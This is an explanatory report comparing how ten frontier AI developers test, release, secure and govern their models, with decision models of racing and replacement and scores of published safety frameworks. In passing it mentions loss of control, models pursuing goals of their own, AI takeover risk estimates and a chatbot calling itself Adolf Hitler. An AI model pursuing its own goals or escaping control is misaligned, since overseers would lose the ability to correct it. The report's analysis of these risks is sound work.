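# How much safety practice varies among frontier AI developers

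## The developers compared and the practices at issue

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A developer's safety practice includes how hard it tests a model before release, whom it lets use the model first, how well it guards the model against theft, and who inside the company can stop a launch. Developers differ in all of these. If one of them were about to build a system more capable than any that exists, how different would the precautions be if another company built it instead?

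Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI still think it is worthwhile for a careful company to stay in the lead, because they expect a careless one would otherwise take its place. This argument holds only if the careful company is much more careful than the companies that could realistically replace it. Several groups have tried to measure this difference. For example, a panel of experts grades companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and the research non-profit SaferAI scores companies' published safety policies.

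### The ten companies

Together, the comparisons cover ten developers. Five are American: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok). Google DeepMind has its head office in London but is counted here with its American parent company. Mistral is French, and DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM) and Moonshot (Kimi) are Chinese.

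Z.ai was formerly called Zhipu, and older documents list it as Zhipu.ai. xAI is now called SpaceXAI, but safety comparisons from before the change use the old name. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX announced in February 2026 that it had bought xAI, as O'Brien (2026) reported. Musk said in May that xAI would cease to exist as a standalone company, and the company was then renamed, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo*.

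The list does not rank the companies by capability. For its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute graded nine of the ten, all but Moonshot. It chose them based on a public leaderboard from April 2026 and their continued investment in frontier systems, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral is the only European firm on its list. The institute kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten at the time of selection. A large gap between the best and worst grades may therefore be between a leader and a firm in no position to build the next frontier system.

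### Who could take the next step

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google led in late 2026 on the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in November with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, with 61, in the ranking that accompanied *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Models from four other developers scored much lower. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46 in late October, and Meta's Muse Wonder had 44 in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had 32 each.

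The order among the leaders depends on the test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology. Yang (2026), in the Chinese-language *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, reported that Gemini 4 models held the top three places for text on 22 November on Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth, level on points with the third. Meta therefore looks close to the leaders on Arena but behind them on GDPx.

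Membership of the leading group also changes within months. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reports that in August xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 61 on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's best model and behind only Anthropic's. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max had the top score on one of that month's tests, a set of banking tasks. By late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on a new, harder version of the index, and Google held the sixth. Google had only recently returned to the leading group with Gemini 4 Argon, released at the end of September. It was Google's first proprietary model above the small "Flash" class in more than seven months, and it scored 23 points more than its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

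Several of the followers publish open-weight models, which anyone can run by downloading their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how far each one trails by counting back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind; it comes from Amazon, a company outside the usual ten. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

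Other tests show a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post analysing 17 benchmarks, estimated a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see and so cannot train on. Similarly, when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October with harder tests and mostly private material, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Three to ten months is a fair range for the lag. That range is based only on public releases, and Raschka points out that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

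These lags matter because a developer's identity makes a difference only among those able to take a given step. A company nine months behind cannot replace Anthropic or OpenAI as the builder of the world's most capable system, though it can build an equally capable one later, when others have had such a system for most of a year. For the question of who goes first, the relevant spread (the gap between the highest and lowest developer on a measure) is among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with xAI and Meta as plausible additions and Moonshot as an outside chance. The spread across all ten matters for what happens once many companies have a dangerous capability.

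### Four practices

Of these practices, testing before release comes first. It centers on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with a severe harm or carry one out itself. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a typical example, Anthropic's testing of its early 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company ran uplift trials, which measure how much more people can do with a model's help, to see how much the model helped novices in biology. It also tested whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Some developers add external testing, in which people outside the company, such as a government institute or a non-profit, test the model.

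Staged release means opening a model to more users step by step, with checks in between. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index in October 2026, Google had opened it only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A company may also limit a launch for reasons other than safety, such as a shortage of computing capacity or a wish to have a few large customers try the product first. Developers often use a new model inside the company before releasing it, a practice known as internal deployment, and checks done only at the public launch miss that period.

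The third practice is security, above all the protection of model weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can try to train away its safeguards. Under OpenAI's published policy, a model that crosses the "High" capability threshold must have security controls even while it is still in development. Outsiders can see very little of how well such controls work. The Future of Life Institute gave up comparing how much companies spend on protecting their weights because companies so rarely disclose it.

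Governance concerns who makes decisions and whether anyone can block them. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the company's accounts of how its models might cause severe harm. OpenAI's leadership can override the group, a power the Future of Life Institute has urged the company to remove. Formal structure is easier to document than what a company does when a worrying test result could delay a launch.

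### Safety frameworks and system cards

Most of what outsiders know about these practices comes from two kinds of company document. One is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it does when a model reaches one. In the version METR examined in December 2025, Anthropic's framework set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Once a model crosses such a threshold, the company has to bring its security and its safeguards against misuse up to a stated standard. Many frameworks also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if stated safety conditions are not met. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight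 for halting development.

A system card, also called a model card, is the report that a developer publishes with a particular model on its capabilities, the tests it went through and its safeguards. The simplest check an outsider can make is to compare the card with the framework, which sets out what the company will do with models in general. This only works if the card is detailed enough to show what the company did with that model.

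A few companies began publishing frameworks on their own initiative in September 2023, and an international summit in Seoul made this an expectation in May 2024. There, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

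Seven of the ten developers were among those sixteen: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not. The commitments were voluntary and let each company choose its own thresholds, so two signatories could both comply fully while setting their thresholds at very different levels of danger. California law now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

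### Promise, disclosure, conduct and behaviour

A study of safety practice can measure what a company promises, what it discloses, what its staff do, and how its models behave after release. Promises appear chiefly in the company's framework, and disclosures in system cards or answers to questionnaires. What staff do includes whether they ran the tests and whether a bad result ever delayed a launch. Anyone with access to a released model can test its behavior without asking the company's permission.

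A developer can do well on one of these and poorly on another. Z.ai joined the Seoul commitments under its old name, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from the company. But Z.ai was one of only five companies, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, to complete the institute's survey that year. It would therefore score poorly in a study of kept promises but get some credit in a study of openness. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer the survey, which could reflect worse practice or just a legal department with other priorities.

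What developers actually do is the most useful thing to know and the hardest to observe. The institute's grades for risk assessment are meant to reflect "implemented assessments, not stated commitments", but the evidence for them comes mostly from the companies' own documents. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice and that it must assume official reports are truthful. Its panel's risk assessment grades therefore reflect conduct only as far as the companies have disclosed it. They would be too low for a careful but secretive developer and too high for one that writes well about mediocre work.

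Tests of released models don't depend on the company's word in this way, but they cover less. A model may refuse every dangerous request in a benchmark while its developer guards the weights poorly. The tests also miss models that a company runs only internally, which may be its most capable ones. The institute itself advises treating benchmark results as a lower bound.

None of the four is the probability of catastrophe. Engineers can check a car's safety rating against decades of accident records, but no such record exists for catastrophes caused by frontier AI, so nobody can yet say how much risk a given test, security measure or committee removes. If one developer scores twice as high as another, its next system might be half as likely to cause a disaster, or almost equally likely if both companies rely on methods that fail in the same way.

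## How large a difference would make the developer decisive

Halving the risk of a catastrophe is always worth something, but it does not always change whether a system is worth building. A cut from 8% to 4% could make the risk acceptable, but a cut from 80% to 40% probably couldn't. To judge whether it matters which company goes ahead, we need to know roughly how large each company's risk is, not only the ratio between the risks, and have some idea of what the others would do if one held back.

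### The unilateralist's curse

A well-known model of actors who can each take a dangerous step alone leaves out differences in care. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of them can take a step that affects the rest without their agreement. In one example, twenty nations are each able to cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, one decides in favor, and the temperature falls. The step has the same value whoever takes it. The members differ only in the random errors they make when estimating that value, and each acts if its own estimate is positive.

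In such a group, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. If each member independently has a probability q of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of N members goes ahead is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Suppose the step's true value is −1 and members' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lone member then wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member does so is about 50% in a group of four and 58% in a group of five. This effect, called the unilateralist's curse, can occur even when members are unselfish and have no average bias toward action.

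The remedies that Bostrom and colleagues propose all make group members less ready to act alone. Members can pool their information, hold a majority vote, or require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one version of the model, each member of a group of four should act only if their estimate is above 1, rather than 0. Letting one arbitrarily chosen member decide, such as the tallest, works almost as well as the higher cutoff, because the most optimistic member no longer decides for everyone.

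Letting the tallest decide works only because the step is equally good or bad whoever takes it. Suppose instead that it is worth +1 if developer A takes it and −1 if developer B does. Voting on whether "someone" should build the system then poses a question with no sensible answer, and letting the tallest decide may put B in charge. A higher cutoff still helps. If both developers wait for an estimate above 1, A goes ahead 50% of the time instead of 84%, and B goes ahead 2% of the time instead of 16%.

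But that assumes B judges its own project as accurately as A does. A company that tests little is likely to have a more dangerous model and less evidence of the danger. If B overrates its project by 1.5, it goes ahead 69% of the time under the ordinary rule and 31% even under the cautious one. Differences in care can therefore make the curse worse.

### The threshold test

Now set the errors aside and ask what the step is really worth in each developer's hands. Suppose developer i takes it and causes a catastrophe with probability p_i. If all goes well the world gains a benefit B, and if not it suffers a loss L, both measured against a world where nobody takes the step. The expected value is

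(1 − p_i)B − p_i L = B − p_i(B + L)

Taking the step does more expected good than harm only when p_i is below the threshold risk, p* = B/(B + L). This threshold depends only on how the loss compares with the benefit. It is 50% if the two are equal, 10% if the loss is nine times the benefit, and 1% if the loss is 99 times the benefit.

The developer's identity is decisive when the threshold lies between two developers' risks. If the benefit is 10 and the loss is 90, the threshold is a 10% risk. A developer with a 5% risk then produces an expected value of +5, and one with a 30% risk produces −20, so it would be better for the world if the first went ahead and the second stopped. When both risks are on the same side of the threshold, the decision is the same for either developer. Risks of 1% and 5% give +9 and +5, so either should go ahead, while risks of 12% and 30% give −2 and −20, so neither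 should. The more careful developer is still better in each pair, sometimes by a lot.

People disagree widely about the threshold, mostly because they disagree about L. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations will set it far below 1%, while someone who thinks mainly of people alive today, many of whom advanced medicine might save, could set it at 10% or higher. Suppose an observer believes the threshold lies between 0.1% and 50% and spreads their belief evenly over orders of magnitude. If one developer is twice as risky as another, and both risks fall in that range, the chance that the threshold lies between them is 11%. For a sixfold difference, such as 5% against 30%, it is 29%. The difference has to be more than about 22-fold before the developer's identity is more likely than not to be decisive.

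The comparison with "nobody takes the step" also makes the test too lenient if the real alternative is to take the step later. Suppose the benefit is still 10 and the loss 90, but waiting would cut the risk to 2% and reduce the benefit by a tenth. Going ahead now is then better than waiting only if the risk is below about 3%, compared with 10% in the simple test. A developer at 5% would therefore do better to wait, even though it passes the simple test. The more safety research can achieve during a delay, the fewer developers are careful enough to go ahead today.

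B may also vary between developers. A system that works as its developer intends could still do harm if the developer uses it to seize power, and two equally safe developers could differ in how likely they are to do that. Each developer would then have its own threshold as well as its own risk. Most comparisons of safety practice measure precautions against accidents and misuse by customers, so they provide evidence about p_i but little about B.

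### When a rival would take the step instead

Companies rarely defend their work by arguing that the risk is below the threshold. They are more likely to argue that someone worse would do it otherwise. If developer i's restraint simply hands the step to developer j, the gain from i going ahead is the difference between the two expected values:

[B − p_i(B + L)] − [B − p_j(B + L)] = (p_j − p_i)(B + L)

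The condition no longer includes a threshold, so going ahead is better whenever i is the safer of the two developers, even if both are terrible. With the same benefit of 10 and loss of 90, a developer with a 60% risk has an expected value of −50, and one with a 70% risk has −60. By this reasoning the first should build the system because −50 is 10 better than −60, although both are far worse than building nothing.

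Anthropic uses this kind of reasoning in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to explain why some of its commitments now depend on what rivals do. The company argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not yet happened but seems likely enough to prepare for.

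Replacement is seldom certain, and the probability matters a great deal. Let r be the chance that the rival takes the step if i holds back. Then i should go ahead when

p_i < (1 − r)p* + r p_j

The acceptable risk moves from the ordinary threshold toward the rival's risk as replacement becomes more likely. With a threshold of 10% and a rival at 30%, a company whose risk is 15% should stop if nobody would replace it, but go ahead if the chance of replacement is above one in four. So two people who agree on every company's risk, and on the value of success and failure, can still disagree about whether the safer company should build because they differ on how likely a rival is to replace it.

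The formula also doesn't account for how soon a replacement would arrive. A replacement from one of the other two leading companies might come within weeks. A replacement from an open-weight developer would come months later, and companies and governments could use that time to prepare.

It also requires each company to judge its rivals, which brings the curse back in a new form. Suppose two companies each have a true risk of 20%, each believes the other's is 30%, and each expects the other to build if it stops. Each concludes that going ahead will cut the risk from 30% to 20%. If both go ahead and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 36%. This can happen even if both companies are honest, as long as each knows its own precautions well and its rival's poorly. Even crude independent comparisons of developers are useful here, since the companies' opinions of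 each other are probably worse.

### When several developers deploy

If many companies can build equally capable systems within months of one another, the world faces all of their risks, and one catastrophe may be enough. For example, if four developers have independent risks of causing a catastrophe of 5%, 5%, 5% and 30%, the chance that all four avoid one is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 60%. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is therefore about 40%.

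| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| One careful developer goes from 5% to 2% | 38% |
| One careful developer goes from 5% to zero | 37% |
| All three careful developers go to zero | 30% |
| The careless developer goes from 30% to 15% | 27% |
| The careless developer goes from 30% to 5% | 19% |

Halving the risk at the fourth company, from 30% to 15%, lowers the overall risk more than eliminating the 5% risk at each of the other three. This is mainly because the fourth company has more risk to remove, since cutting its risk by one percentage point lowers the overall risk only about 1.4 times as much as the same cut at one of the others. A developer at 5% can cut at most five points, and the last few may be very hard to find, while the careless company might get to 15% by copying what the others already do.

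In this setting the least careful developer who can build the system matters most. Neither the best company's score nor the average is a good guide to the total risk. The threshold test also changes, because a careful company can pass it alone and still belong to a group that fails it. For example, three developers at 5% each have a combined risk of 14%, which is above a threshold of 10%.

Independence is a strong assumption. The companies use similar training methods and safety techniques and hire from the same pool of researchers, so their systems may fail for the same reasons. Suppose the risks are so closely linked that whenever a careful developer's system fails, the careless developer's system fails too. The total risk is then the careless developer's 30%, and cutting a careful developer's risk to 2% does not change it.

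A middle case is more plausible. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the shared methods fail for everyone, and the rest of each company's risk is its own. The total risk is then about 32%. No company can get below 4% by applying its existing methods more diligently, and an observer can't learn anything about that part of the risk by comparing the companies' diligence. Better methods would help all four companies at once if whoever found them shared them. Correlation lowers the total risk for a given set of individual risks, but it also makes a careful company's diligence matter less and its published research matter more.

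Which of these cases applies depends on what the first company to build a very capable system can do with it. If the company could use it to prevent others from building dangerous versions, or to help everyone defend against them, the risk from that first developer would matter most. If it could do neither, the careless developer would still eventually build its own.

### Safety under competition

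The calculations above treat each developer's risk as fixed, but it may depend on the developer's competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that choose how safe to be while racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care which team wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on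 safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level. In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if the team does win, which is ε/n because each team wins equally often. Setting gain equal to cost gives

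s = μ/(en)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both mean less safety.

Teams might instead know their own capability, or everybody's. The formulas for the three cases give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
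| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The direction of the effects is more useful than the percentages, which are not forecasts because nobody knows the real value of μ or e. Adding teams usually increases the danger. The effect reverses when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because a larger field makes a highly skilled winner more likely, and highly skilled teams take fewer risks. Surprisingly, the safest condition is always the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that learns it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to cut corners. Today's developers can see each other's benchmark scores within days of a release, which puts them closer to the last column than to the first.

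When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 runs a 50% risk, and the same leader ahead by 0.1 runs a 90% risk. The runner-up's enmity matters because the leader gives up just enough safety to make it pointless for the runner-up to try to overtake, so a well-meaning leader with a ruthless rival close behind would behave much like a ruthless leader.

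The model gives every team the same goals and the same enmity, so it can't show that a developer's character is unimportant. A real company might accept falling behind where these teams would not, or might give more weight to avoiding a disaster than its rivals do. The model does show that large differences in risk can appear between companies with identical values, and that these differences can disappear when the race gets closer. A safety score from a period of little competitive pressure may not predict what the same company does when a rival is two weeks from launching.

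*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a more recent National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the total toward speed and raises the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, a firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI changes from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Every developer is then on the wrong side of its own threshold, and replacing one with another would not help.

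### The case for a careful leader

Anthropic has argued since 2023 that the world is better off with a safety-focused company among the leaders. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's models should behave, calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. In the terms used above, the bet requires both that r is close to 1 ("regardless") and that p_i is well below p_j ("safety-focused").

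Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives another reason for a careful company to work at the frontier, which applies even if it doesn't displace a rival. Anthropic thinks good safety research requires the most capable models, because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, some safety techniques work only on large models, and convincing evidence that large models are dangerous would have to come from large models. A careful company at the frontier could then lower everyone's risk, including the careless developer's. Anthropic also concedes that research motivated by safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

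If a fifth company with a 5% risk joins the four-developer example and replaces nobody, the total risk rises from 40% to 43%. To offset this, the newcomer would have to bring the careless developer's risk down from 30% to about 26%. That seems a small reduction, and there is some evidence that Anthropic has this kind of influence. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, that eleven others followed, and that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This shows influence over documents and laws, but it is unclear whether that influence reduced any developer's risk by four points. Anthropic's influence could also raise risk. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat the weakening of its promises in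 2026 as an excuse to weaken their own. A newcomer might also make the race tighter, and in the racing model that alone could cancel the benefit.

Anthropic describes three possible worlds in its 2023 document, and does not claim that a careful leader helps in all of them. In the optimistic world, existing safety techniques are already nearly good enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Roughly, all developers fall below the threshold in the optimistic world, some fall on each side of it in the intermediate world, and all fall above it in the pessimistic world. Whether to go ahead could depend on the choice of developer only in the intermediate world. Anthropic writes that it should act as though the pessimistic world is possible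 until it has enough evidence to rule that world out.

Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 post *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* estimates the risk of an AI takeover under different levels of effort, including how much the leading company does. These estimates are closer to what the threshold test needs than any company's score is, because they are probabilities of the bad outcome itself. But they are for levels of effort, not for particular companies. By these estimates, the developer's identity would be decisive only if the companies that might lead would make different levels of effort under the pressure they faced at the time, and if the threshold fell between the resulting risks.

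Even people who worry about AI catastrophe disagree about whether to back a careful company. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists "successful-but-careful AI projects" as one of four kinds of useful work, along with alignment research, standards and monitoring, and information security. It calls such projects highly controversial and notes that many of its intended readers assume they do more harm than good.

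### The case that nobody is careful enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for halting the development of superintelligence, reject the bet. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. If they are right, every p_i is close to 1, far above any reasonable threshold, and p_j − p_i is close to zero, so even the argument from replacement fails.

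They also argue that today's companies would fail through incompetence even if the task were technically possible. They consider Anthropic reckless too, because its plans are vague and it has changed voluntary commitments at the last minute when it could not meet them. In their view, it gets credit for safety only because observers judge it against other developers. This is a fair concern about any ranking, since the top company may still be inadequate and most comparisons of AI developers set no independent minimum standard.

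Outsiders can study the claim about competence by checking whether companies keep their promises and how well their safeguards work, and they might find that one company is much more competent than the rest. The technical claim is not open to such study, and if current methods cannot control a superintelligence at all, even the company with the best testing and security fails. Anthropic similarly warns in its own document that the most pessimistic worlds might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Good results on today's models are therefore weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares.

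Their supplement also disputes the idea that careless companies will fall behind because carelessness goes with incompetence. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people after managers played down a known flaw. Both remained giants in competitive industries. In July 2025, xAI won a contract with the US Defense Department at about the time its chatbot was identifying itself as Adolf Hitler. A few cases can't show how often companies benefit from cutting corners, but they do show that the market does not reliably remove the developer with the 30% risk.

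One reply to the pessimists is that they describe an extreme case. A commenter in a forum discussion of *When AI builds itself*, a piece from the Anthropic Institute, argues that a company certain of doom should stop racing and a company certain of safety should race. At any risk from 1% to 80%, the commenter reasons, a company has a case for continuing if it believes its safety techniques are better than its rivals'. The arithmetic supports part of this, since two developers' risks can differ by many percentage points only if at least one of them is well away from both zero and 100%. But the whole argument depends on the company's belief that its techniques are better, which is the belief most likely to be wrong.

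Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a civilization-level catastrophe from AI at 10% to 25%, according to the same supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares. If a company's own system carried a 10% risk, building it would pass the simple threshold test only for someone who thinks a catastrophe is less than nine times as bad as success is good. At 25%, the limit falls to three times. Many people would consider a catastrophe worse than either limit allows, so a defense of building at such risks has to rest on replacement. Amodei's figure covers the technology as a whole, so it does not show how much lower the risk would be if Anthropic built the system instead of OpenAI. Forecasts that do compare named developers are mostly informal guesses on forums.

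Other critics accept the argument from replacement but think companies draw the wrong conclusion from it. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic faces a collective action problem, but argue that if only regulation can solve it, the company should push harder for regulation than it does. They also think an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act. If so, a leading company has some control over r, because stopping and explaining why could make a rival less likely to take its place.

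AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes further. It recommends a scenario in which the United States and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Because the delay allows ten more years of safety research, the relevant comparison is between building now and building later, rather than between developers. Even a company much safer than its rivals could therefore be wrong to build now.

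## Scores of published safety frameworks

Outsiders can compare published safety frameworks more easily than any other part of a company's safety practice. But only five of the ten developers had published one by the end of 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral and Z.ai had not, though both had promised to at the Seoul summit.

### Which elements each framework contains

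In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR checked twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployed models, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests designed to bring out everything a model can do, a schedule for testing, oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy.

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta contain all nine elements. xAI's contains six. It lacks conditions for halting development, a schedule for testing, and a stated intention to test models at their full ability. The framework of Cohere, a Canadian company, contains the fewest, with four.

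The score records only whether each item is present, so one vague sentence about oversight counts as much as a detailed procedure. It also doesn't reflect how many dangers a framework covers. Google DeepMind and Meta both score nine out of nine, but Meta's framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's covers five dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; and models that pursue goals of their own.

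### How SaferAI grades a framework

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria, which makes 780 scores in all, and published a quotation and a reason for each score. The criteria adapt risk management practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

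- **Risk identification:** which dangers the company looks for, and how it thinks each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it will accept, and what measurements would show that a model exceeds that.
- **Risk treatment:** security, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control, and monitoring.
- **Risk governance:** who decides, who can object, and who audits.

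A framework that doesn't mention a criterion gets 0% for it. A bare mention gets 10%, partial treatment 25%, moderate 50%, detailed 75%, excellent 90%, and exemplary 100%. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than hedged ones such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

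For example, SaferAI scores frameworks on risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Ideally, a company would state its tolerance in numbers, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. The score gives equal weight to whether the framework describes a tolerance in words for every danger, whether it attaches probabilities to those descriptions, and whether it puts numbers on both severity and probability.

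Meta scored 75% on the first because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. It scored 10% on the second, for expressing a hope that publishing its approach would help people quantify risks, and 0% on the third. The average of the three, 28%, makes up 80% of the score for risk tolerance. The other 20% depends on how the company arrived at its tolerance, for instance by consulting regulators or the public. Meta scored 0% on that part, so its total was 22%, which was still the highest of the twelve.

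OpenAI got 16%. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't state what chance of such harm it would accept. xAI got 13% for naming a level of harm from misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it has no equivalent for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 4%. Its thresholds refer to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe".

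None of the twelve companies states what probability of catastrophe it would accept. The threshold test requires this number, and without it nobody can show that a company has exceeded its limit.

### The scores

| | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
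| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

Cohere scored lowest of the twelve, at 8%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard. It describes practices that other high-risk industries had decades to develop.

The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means little. An average criterion is worth about 1.5% of the total, so raising a company from 25% to 50% on one of them adds about 0.4 points. The line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is blurry, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, and changing two or three borderline ratings could reverse the order of the top two companies. The 14-point gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is more meaningful, because closing it would take about 35 such changes, all in DeepMind's favor.

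But much of that gap comes from governance, where Anthropic scores 49% and Google DeepMind 12%. On the average of the other three groups, OpenAI leads with 33%, followed by Anthropic with 29%, and Google DeepMind and Meta with 23% each. This narrows the spread among the three companies most likely to build the next frontier system from 14 points to 9. Whether Anthropic's framework is better than OpenAI's therefore depends on how much weight a reader gives to named officers, reporting channels and outside oversight.

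In risk analysis, by contrast, all five developers score between 21% and 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so an AI company can copy them if it wants to. But nobody has a proven method for deciding how dangerous a new AI model is, or for showing that safeguards reduce the danger to a stated level.

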